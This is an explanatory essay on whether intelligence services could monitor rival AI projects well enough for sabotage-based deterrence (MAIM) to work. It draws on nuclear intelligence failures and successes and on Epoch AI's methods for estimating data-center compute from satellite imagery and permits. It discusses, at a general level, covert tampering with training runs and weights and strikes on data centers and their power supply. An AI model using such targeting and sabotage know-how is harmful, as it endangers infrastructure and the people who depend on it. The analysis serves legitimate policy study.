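# Whether states can see rival AI projects well enough to deter them by threat of sabotage

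## The sabotage proposal and what it asks intelligence services to see

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers. Any state that sought dominance through artificial intelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, which might deter it from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposed the idea and modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers.

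The way companies build advanced AI gives saboteurs a physical target. To train a model, a developer runs a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that fix how it behaves) until it performs well. The largest projects concentrate this processing, known as compute, in data centers holding billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The finished weights are files, which a thief can copy. A hostile state can therefore target the buildings, the power supply, the training process or the finished model. The deterrent depends on whether that state can see enough of the project to know when to act.

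### Why rivals would sabotage, and why that might deter

Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, if one state is close to building it and no other is, rival states are in danger whether the builder keeps control of the system or loses it.

Replying to critics of the paper in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a state that keeps control of its AI system might develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, among other things. They worry more about its general ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else. Such a state might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear arsenals. In their example, an American promise to use the system only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia. If the builder loses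 control, the danger extends to every state, including the builder's allies. A rival has reason to stop the project in either case, so it need not work out which of the two will happen.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in AI from 2022 to 2025, and doubt that such a gap amounts to domination. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become unbridgeable if AI systems began to design their successors without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion.

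TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed from the week of the paper's release, describes a scenario in which Beijing overtakes the American laboratories and comes close to superintelligence. It argues that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same if the positions were reversed. Hendrycks and Khoja say the means exist because the data centers are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

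The prospect of sabotage deters a would-be builder that expects it. States that seek a monopoly, Hendrycks and colleagues write, "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", which gives them less reason to spend money on it. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car so that thieves look for an easier one. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act itself, as when a government promises economic sanctions against an invader whether or not the invasion succeeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classes the sabotage of AI projects as denial and attacks on anything else as punishment. Denial requires more intelligence than punishment, because a state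 must not only know that a rival has crossed the line but also find the project and its essential parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM both as a forecast and as a policy. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and breaks the forecast into three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is in the lead. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence. The second is that China will then carry out sabotage that delays American development by at least six months, and the third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. He gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies them to reach roughly 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement and shouldn't be given much weight. His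 first claim already assumes a good deal of successful spying, because China has to follow American progress closely enough to become alarmed in time.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues list a state's options in order of escalation. The first is espionage, in which intelligence agencies learn the details of a rival's project. The second is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with the training data or the weights, or a hacker degrades the training so that the model performs poorly. The next options are overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling or the power plant that supplies it, and kinetic attacks, meaning physical destruction with missiles or bombs. The last is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on the AI project itself a maiming attack.

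Others have described similar escalation ladders. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, lists infiltration and cyberattack as the earlier options against a Chinese lead and bombing as the last and most dangerous. Delaney's list also includes assassinating leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude, which would wreck electronics across a continent.

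An escalation ladder lets the attacker stop at any rung. A rival that suffers a small loss has a chance to back down, and the attacker, who may not know how well the milder methods work, can find out before trying harsher ones. The methods also require different intelligence. Covert sabotage requires detailed access, since nobody can subtly spoil a training run without knowing how the developer conducts it. A missile strike requires little more than coordinates, but the attacker must be confident that they are right, because a government that bombs the wrong building cannot pretend afterwards that nothing happened. A state with poor access to a rival's project might therefore be unable to use the milder methods and be left with those for which a mistake would be most serious.

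### Prevention in place of retaliation

MAIM borrows its name from MAD but works differently. Under MAD, a state that suffers a nuclear attack answers with one just as devastating, and the prospect of this deters both sides from attacking first. Wildeford and Delaney list what makes this work, including an unmistakable trigger, a visible launch, a known attacker, and weapons that survive the first strike and reliably reach their targets. Intelligence only has to establish that an attack has taken place and who launched it. Deterrence can hold even if warning fails, provided that enough weapons survive to strike back.

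Under MAIM, the deterring state acts before the rival's project is finished, rather than in response to an attack, based on a judgement about what the project will become. If it waits until it is certain, the rival may already be able to withstand any response. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference from MAD, and compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme rather than to Cold War missile silos. They object to critics who fault MAIM for lacking features of MAD, since a scheme that does not rely on retaliation does not need a secure second strike.

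They also hold that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. That is true of the risk in general, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a rival will learn from early steps on the ladder that it has crossed a line. A developer whose training run fails for no apparent reason does not learn this, and may suspect an engineering fault. A covert attack can serve as a warning only if somebody lets the victim know that it was an attack and what provoked it.

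*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws other lessons from the Cold War. Its strategy is to promote stability by making a country's AI industry more resilient, which would presumably require less of the country's spies.

### What the deterring state has to know

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on the strategic choices that advanced AI presents, says that a regime of threatened sabotage depends on how visible the dangerous activities are, how well states can sabotage them, and how much time passes between a dangerous step and its consequences. MIRI's conditions for deterrence include a red line (a communicated threshold for a response) that the deterring state can monitor. These requirements amount to six questions for an intelligence service.

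1. Does the project exist? A state cannot threaten a project of which it has never heard, and a developer confident of its secrecy has little to fear from threats in general.

2. Where is it? The answer may be a list of places. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can move training to a new site after an attack, or spread it over several from the start. An attacker who knows of three data centers out of five may achieve only a delay.

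3. How capable is it? Developers themselves have trouble with this. MIRI observes that they cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training through further tuning and through the tools that engineers build around it. A foreign service has to make the same estimate from a distance.

4. Has it crossed the line? The line that the proponents name is an intelligence recursion. Since AI takes over research work by degrees, an observer could know a great deal about a project and still be unsure of the answer.

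5. How much time remains? Specialists in nuclear proliferation speak of breakout time, the time that a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The AI equivalent runs from the crossing of the line to a decisive advantage, and it has to exceed the time needed to detect the crossing, decide on a response and carry it out, all added together. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years. If it took weeks, a service that needed two months to confirm its suspicions would be of no use.

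6. Did the sabotage work? MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An AI developer that discovers tampering can go back to a saved copy from before the damage and continue. The saboteur must therefore keep watching after the attack, often through an access route that the attack has just exposed. Otherwise it may stop too early, or climb to the next rung when it had no need to.

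### What the proponents say about seeing

Hendrycks and colleagues are most confident about the first two questions. They conclude that if the United States gathered its researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence, as in the Manhattan Project, the site would be "easily observed by satellite" and open to attack. They also expect undeclared data centers to be visible from orbit. They expect states to learn what goes on inside through espionage, above all hacking, which they consider relatively easy.

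The compound is a convenient example because it stands alone and has a single, obvious purpose. The purpose of most large data centers is harder to identify. The same chips that train a dangerous model can answer customers' questions or serve a company's ordinary business, and a photograph of the roof looks much the same in each case. The proposal acknowledges this difficulty and calls for states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from consumer services, so that nobody sabotages a data center that merely runs a chatbot. It recommends inspections, which the threat of sabotage would help to secure, to do what espionage alone cannot. The TIME op-ed calls for more surveillance of foreign AI programmes, which suggests that its writers do not think the present amount sufficient.

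According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, companies would also need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to follow their progress and, if necessary, interfere. Delaney concludes that a government that prefers MAIM to a race should refrain from the highest grade of cybersecurity, which is a strange thing to ask of a government. A company that improves its defences for commercial reasons could also unintentionally prevent a foreign intelligence service from following its work.

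Hendrycks and Khoja concede that states might escalate early or by miscalculation when they can't see rival AI projects clearly, but the two blame this on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM.

### Two ways of being wrong

Miscalculation can go in two directions, and it helps to measure them separately. A smoke alarm that sounds in 95 of every 100 kitchen fires has a hit rate of 95 per cent. The five fires it doesn't sound for are misses, or false negatives. If the alarm also sounds on 10 of every 100 evenings when someone is only making toast, its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, and those ten alarms are false positives.

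A state watching a rival's AI projects can miss a dangerous project, which then continues undisturbed, or raise a false alarm, which may lead to an attack on a data center that was doing nothing unusual. If the state responds to fainter signs in order to miss less, it will usually raise more false alarms. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, it needs better information.

Deterrence requires both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that every alarm leads to sabotage and that the watching state has the same rates as the smoke alarm. A rival that crosses the line then suffers sabotage 95 per cent of the time, and one that respects it 10 per cent of the time, so crossing adds 85 percentage points to the risk. If the false-alarm rate rises to 60 per cent, the watching state still catches as many dangerous projects, but crossing the line adds only 35 points.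 A rival that will probably lose its data centers anyway has much less reason to hold back.

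## Nuclear programmes that intelligence found, missed and imagined

No government has admitted to sabotaging a rival's AI project, so there is no record from which to calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates. The nearest comparison is with the large, costly nuclear programmes that several states have tried to hide since the 1940s. Declassified estimates and official inquiries show what these states' rivals believed at the time and why.

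Even the nuclear record can't show how often intelligence services judge programmes correctly. The cases below are famous ones involving a few secretive governments and the mostly American and Israeli services that watched them. There is no inquiry when a service correctly leaves a harmless programme alone, and programmes that nobody ever found can't be counted. The cases are better evidence of how services make mistakes and what corrects them.

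### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb but expected the first one later than it came. In 1945 Stalin decided to push for a bomb. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum that the director of the CIA sent to President Truman in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA's estimates office had repeated the 1953 forecast five days earlier, and according to Burr (2009) it did so again three weeks after the test because it was so cut off from the government's scientific intelligence work.

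Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the error largely to analysts' belief that the Soviet Union's shortage of high-grade uranium ore would hold its programme back. They also assumed that each step would take the Soviets about as long as it had taken the Americans.

Analysts had better evidence of the Soviet programme than their estimates of its uranium ore. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside nuclear work, and shipping papers showed three rail cars of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. In June 1947 analysts concluded that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors. They noted that their estimate of Soviet ore was too low to support a programme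 of that size, but they didn't revise it. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The Air Force detected the test itself. It had begun to fly weather planes with filters that could catch radioactive dust, and on 3 September one plane brought some back from a flight between Japan and Alaska. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. Burr describes how scientists then collected more samples from air and rain, which several laboratories analysed separately. Within three weeks they concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

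An alarm that is correct once in 112 times is still useful if each alert leads only to another flight and some laboratory work, but a government that treated each alert as grounds for an attack would have been wrong 111 times first. The system could also detect only finished bombs. Its discovery of the Soviet bomb helped bring about American rearmament in 1950, but came too late for anyone to prevent the Soviet Union from building one.

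### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq hid a much larger nuclear programme than anyone suspected. Davis and Kay, who served on the UN inspection teams sent after the 1991 Gulf War, describe it in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). The programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade. In 1982 it turned to calutrons, machines that use a strong magnetic field to separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the more common kind. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, and Western experts did not expect anyone to use them again.

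In November 1990 American agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme, according to the official inquiry into American intelligence on Iraqi weapons (WMD Commission, *Report to the President of the United States*, 2005). Inspectors later concluded that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

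The main plant stood in the open at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, with a 175-megawatt substation and a process building about as big as a football pitch. Iraq was building a copy in the north of the country. During the war analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane returning from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. The United States learned from their reaction that the building was important, but still did not know what it was for. Much of the explanation came from an Iraqi who fled the country while the first inspectors were there, and who said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project.

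Other sources of information had failed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, regularly visited the research centre where Iraq developed the calutrons, but checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Iraq ordered the magnets' huge iron cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. The vacuum parts and electronics were ordinary laboratory goods that anyone could buy.

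Outsiders therefore took about nine years to discover the calutrons, and did so only because of a war. The Security Council made inspection a condition of the ceasefire, and the inspectors supervised the destruction of the equipment. They got a fuller account only in 1995, when Hussein Kamil, who had directed Iraq's military industry, defected. That year the IAEA described a crash programme, previously unknown to it, to recover bomb material from reactor fuel that its inspectors were supposed to be safeguarding. War damage had prevented Iraq from carrying it out.

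Iraqi officials told the inspectors that they turned to secret enrichment because Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. This account suited them, and Davis and Kay say that Osirak's real purpose is still unknown. If the officials' account is true, an early preventive attack made the programme much harder to detect.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA concluded they were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be for rockets, and the IAEA agreed. An Army centre that specialised in conventional weapons told the CIA that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. The centre was badly mistaken, because in 1996 Iraq had declared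 to inspectors a rocket that used tubes of exactly the same size and material.

In October 2002 the agencies judged in a joint estimate, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Department of Energy rejected the argument based on the tubes but accepted the conclusion on other grounds, such as Iraq's purchases of magnets and balancing machines, which also had civilian uses. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons and found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

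Missing Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war contributed to the false alarm of 2002. The WMD Commission found that analysts feared a second surprise and had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA suggested that this was a cover story. Satellite images showed some construction at a suspect site but revealed little about its purpose. The commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. Historians still argue about how much the estimate influenced the decision to invade, but it formed part of the public case for war.

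An informant code-named Curveball supplied nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants, and he had made it up. Analysts relied on him partly because his stories fitted what they already believed.

### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building beside the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Seven months later the White House announced in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that the building had been a secret nuclear reactor, built with help from North Korea. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that American officials traced the first talks between Syria and North Korea to 1997. Construction began in about 2001, so intelligence services identified the reactor after about six years of building, but before it was running.

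Satellite images showed that the building was a large box, but not what it contained. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), a blog post by an independent analyst, responded to the news of photographs from inside with "Well, finally, some evidence." The photographs showed a reactor core like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea had made plutonium for its bombs.

Officials didn't establish what Syria meant to do with the reactor. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, they ruled out electricity generation because the site had no power lines, but had only "low confidence" that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. One reason, The Washington Times (2008) reported, was that they could find no plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel.

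George W. Bush later wrote that he had refused an Israeli request to bomb the reactor because his intelligence agencies would not say that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel bombed it anyway, so two allied governments that shared their intelligence made opposite decisions. They disagreed about how much certainty an attack requires, and better pictures might not have settled the disagreement. Officials told The Washington Times that the US government then kept quiet for seven months to avoid provoking Syria into retaliating.

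### Natanz and Fordow

Hendrycks and Khoja model MAIM on the campaign against Iran, so Iran's record is especially relevant. An Iranian opposition group in exile publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors first saw it in February 2003. Construction had started only about two years before the announcement, but Iran had been working on centrifuges since the 1980s. American officials said afterwards they had already known about the site. Governments responded with negotiations, and later with sanctions.

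Fordow was a clearer success. Iran built this second plant inside a mountain near Qom, and American, British and French intelligence watched the work for several years without saying so. In September 2009 Iran declared the plant to the IAEA, apparently because it had realised that others knew. The three governments made this public a few days later, more than two years before the plant began to enrich uranium. They pointed out that its planned 3,000 or so centrifuges were far too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. They had found the plant early enough to try sanctions and negotiation again instead of attacking.

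### Finding out whether sabotage has worked

The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Outside analysts estimate that Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant in late 2009 and early 2010, which matches MIRI's figure of 11 per cent. Iran replaced them within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009.

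These figures exist because IAEA inspectors were visiting Natanz and counting the centrifuges. Even so, nobody can say exactly how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme, because that depends on how many centrifuges Iran would have run without it and how many of the losses were ordinary breakdowns, to which this centrifuge model was prone.

The strikes of June 2025 were far more destructive, and their effect is harder to measure. Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and on 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the programme was "obliterated". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a preliminary assessment, leaked within days, that the programme had been delayed by months. The director of the CIA then said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at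 one to two years. The people who gave these estimates had much the same satellite pictures of plants that were partly underground.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Before the strikes Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that a bomb usually needs. As of November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the IAEA could not verify where this material was or what condition it was in. In March the agency's director had said he believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

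Iran also declared a plant on 12 June 2025 that no inspector has seen. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the Israeli bombing began. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), citing a confidential report by the agency, reported that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats think it is in the Isfahan tunnels, which were among the targets, but they are not certain.

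The attacks on Iran ended the IAEA's access to the bombed sites, which had been the best source of information about what the attacks achieved. Before June 2025 the agency inspected sites in Iran almost daily. It returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, but Iran has never let it back into the bombed ones, and since the United States and Israel began a second war in February 2026 the agency has had access only to the Bushehr power station. An Iranian deputy foreign minister, quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat, said the request to inspect the damaged sites was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. He had a motive for saying so, but an inspection would certainly show this. The State Department now offers $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that it still lacks information it wants.

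An attacker who destroyed a data center would face a similar difficulty. Satellites could show the ruined building, as they did at Natanz, but not whether the developer had kept a copy of the weights elsewhere, and weights are easier to move than uranium. A developer under attack would also have good reason to expel foreign visitors, stop publishing and change its passwords.

### What carries over to AI

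Large AI projects resemble these nuclear programmes. They need big buildings and a lot of electricity, as Tarmiya did. They buy specialised goods from abroad, and such purchases can reveal more than buildings do, as the calcium from Bitterfeld did. They also employ many people, any of whom might talk. An insider helped to explain the Iraqi programme in 1991, though the Curveball case shows that insiders' stories need checking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judges that rivals can probably see AI projects well at present, because the most advanced training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

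The main difference between nuclear programmes and AI projects is how easily an observer can rule out an innocent explanation. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are radioactive and have few civilian uses. Analysts could infer that a reactor without power lines was not a power station, or that Fordow was the wrong size to make fuel for one. They can rarely make such an inference about an AI data centre, because it has many ordinary uses. Iraq's aluminium tubes are a closer parallel. American experts had the tubes themselves and a declared rocket to compare them with, but still disagreed about the tubes' purpose until after the invasion.

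AI also lacks an equivalent of the nuclear test. Radioactive dust from the Soviet bomb proved that a test had taken place, even to people who had predicted otherwise. Foreign intelligence agencies would have to infer from less direct signs that an AI system had started to design its own successors.

American analysts also wrongly expected rivals to do things the American way. They assumed the Soviet programme would follow the American timetable, and they overlooked Iraq's calutrons because the United States had given up the technology. A state could easily make the same mistake about a rival AI developer that uses fewer chips or different methods than the state's own companies do.

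Time may matter more than any of these differences. Iraq's calutron work went undetected for about nine years, but outsiders could still stop it because enriching uranium is slow. If an intelligence recursion took only months, as Hendrycks and Khoja think possible, an intelligence service as slow as those in the nuclear cases would probably detect it only after it was over.

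## Satellite imagery and power use: Epoch AI's map of large data centers

A large AI data center is easier to recognise than the plant at Tarmiya, which American analysts saw from the air without working out what it was for. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, maintains a public map of large AI data centers. It relies mainly on commercial satellite pictures and public records, so any government could do the same, and a competent intelligence service should be able to find out at least as much.

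According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the project began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By the end of November 2026 Epoch AI covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

### From a news story to a count of chips

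According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, The New York Times alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They looked through satellite pictures of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Some finds are accidental. The researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

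Unlike a warehouse or a factory, an AI data center combines rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby.

The researchers then look for permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel and pollute the air, so an American developer normally needs an air-quality permit to install them. The application may give the number and size of the generators, the owner's name and the layout of the planned buildings. Many local governments put these documents online. The generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup power than they need to run at full load.

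Free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of ten metres, which is good enough to date the clearing of land and the construction of buildings. The researchers need a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer to count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

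Counting fans is useful because nearly all the electricity that a chip consumes turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts the capacity of a unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

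IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. A second formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

These two overheads cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. The second formula requires knowing which chip the building contains, which satellite images can't show. Unless the company has disclosed the chip, the researchers infer it from estimates of what the owner was buying at the time, and assume that chips go into use about three months after their sale.

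### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which older sources call xAI. Land clearing began in February 2025. Epoch AI's page on the site, *Colossus 2*, records 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025, enough to support about 200 megawatts. By 19 October, the gas turbines that power the site from just across the state border in Mississippi looked connected. Epoch AI believes the first group of chips was running by then, less than eight months after land clearing began.

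SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing provides a check on this estimate. It describes a first group of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each processor counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the group equals 278,000 H100-equivalents. Someone who had only the September picture and guessed the type of chip correctly would have calculated about 92,000 processors, roughly a sixth fewer than the company reported.

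By June 2026 the site was much bigger. The filing implied 946 megawatts of IT power, while the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 and the power supply about 900. In late November 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Days earlier it had listed 946 megawatts and ranked an Amazon site in Indiana as the largest in the world by power. The increase of almost a third may reflect new equipment as well as better information, but anyone relying on the hub would have used the lower figure until the update.

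### How wrong the estimates can be

Colossus 2 is a favourable case because the owner published its own numbers. Without published numbers, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, since the same equipment can run at different settings. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In others the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, but the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 170 megawatts, that range is about 120 to 240.

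One of the almost exact estimates was for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model used these to calculate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implies nearly the same figure. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building at the site, so the accurate cooling estimate did not show how much computing equipment the building held.

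Omaha also shows how much estimates of compute depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that the first building, in operation since April 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that the third, which it thinks started up in June 2026, has 111,000 for the same 79 megawatts, because it assumes newer Google chips. If Google replaced the chips in the first building, that building's compute could more than double without any change to the roof.

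The researchers can also misidentify the equipment. They mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they could easily miss a similar mistake that led to a plausible figure. Amazon's standard data centers are another problem, because they have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

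Many sites are not on the hub. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the hub covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and often misses those below 100 megawatts. Sites of around that size can now hold a lot of computing power. With chips like those at Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would hold nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000 at the largest single site in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government with more analysts and a longer list of addresses could find many of the missing sites, which are not necessarily hidden.

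Even if a site is measured perfectly, its users may be unknown. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, and the terms for a given building are often secret. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site. It lists three users at Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, its competitor Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes programming tools. A foreign government that attacked Colossus 2 to stop one of them would interrupt the work of all three.

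### Construction, heat and electricity

Satellite images are particularly good for checking claims about construction. The study by the Federation of American Scientists followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken on 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

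This kind of monitoring gives a rival some warning of a new data center, since the sites on the original hub took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. But a developer could begin a dangerous project years later in a data center that everyone already knows about. The study concludes that satellite pictures are less useful once a site is running, because little changes on the outside.

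Thermal cameras might help, since they measure heat directly. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal picture of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). The picture shows heat from the cooling systems and substations, and SatVu presents it as evidence of what the site was doing at the time. However, the site is a bitcoin mine, which uses 700 megawatts (Space.com, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*). The picture was also old. It came from HotSat-1, a satellite that had worked only from June to December 2023 (ESA, *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*) and whose camera had already failed (Payload, *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*).

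SatVu now has a replacement satellite in orbit. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* describes pictures released in May 2026, one of which showed an Indian refinery running below capacity. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the same method can show whether all or only part of a data center is live. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible because a building full of idle chips gives off much less heat than a busy one. Thermal images would help distinguish a working data center from an empty shell, but not AI from bitcoin mining, since both turn electricity into heat.

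Observers can also look at electricity supply. When a utility can't provide enough power quickly, developers install their own generators, which are easy to see. Local permits allowed xAI 15 gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. The generators can also be some distance from the computers. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus 2 gets its power through transmission lines from a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. An observer who looked only at the data center would miss important evidence, and an attacker might prefer to target the power plant.

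Grid operators know more about a data center's power use than satellite images show, because they measure the load directly. In the summer of 2024, an equipment fault made 60 data centers in northern Virginia switch to backup generators at once, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The public learned of it from regulatory filings, according to the trade magazine DCD. Such filings appear long after the event and may cover dozens of sites together. To follow one data center hour by hour, a foreign intelligence service would need access to the utility's data.

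### The hub's view of China

Most of the data centers Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, although it accepts smaller ones abroad to make the map more balanced. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a detailed study of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which shows the method can work in China too.

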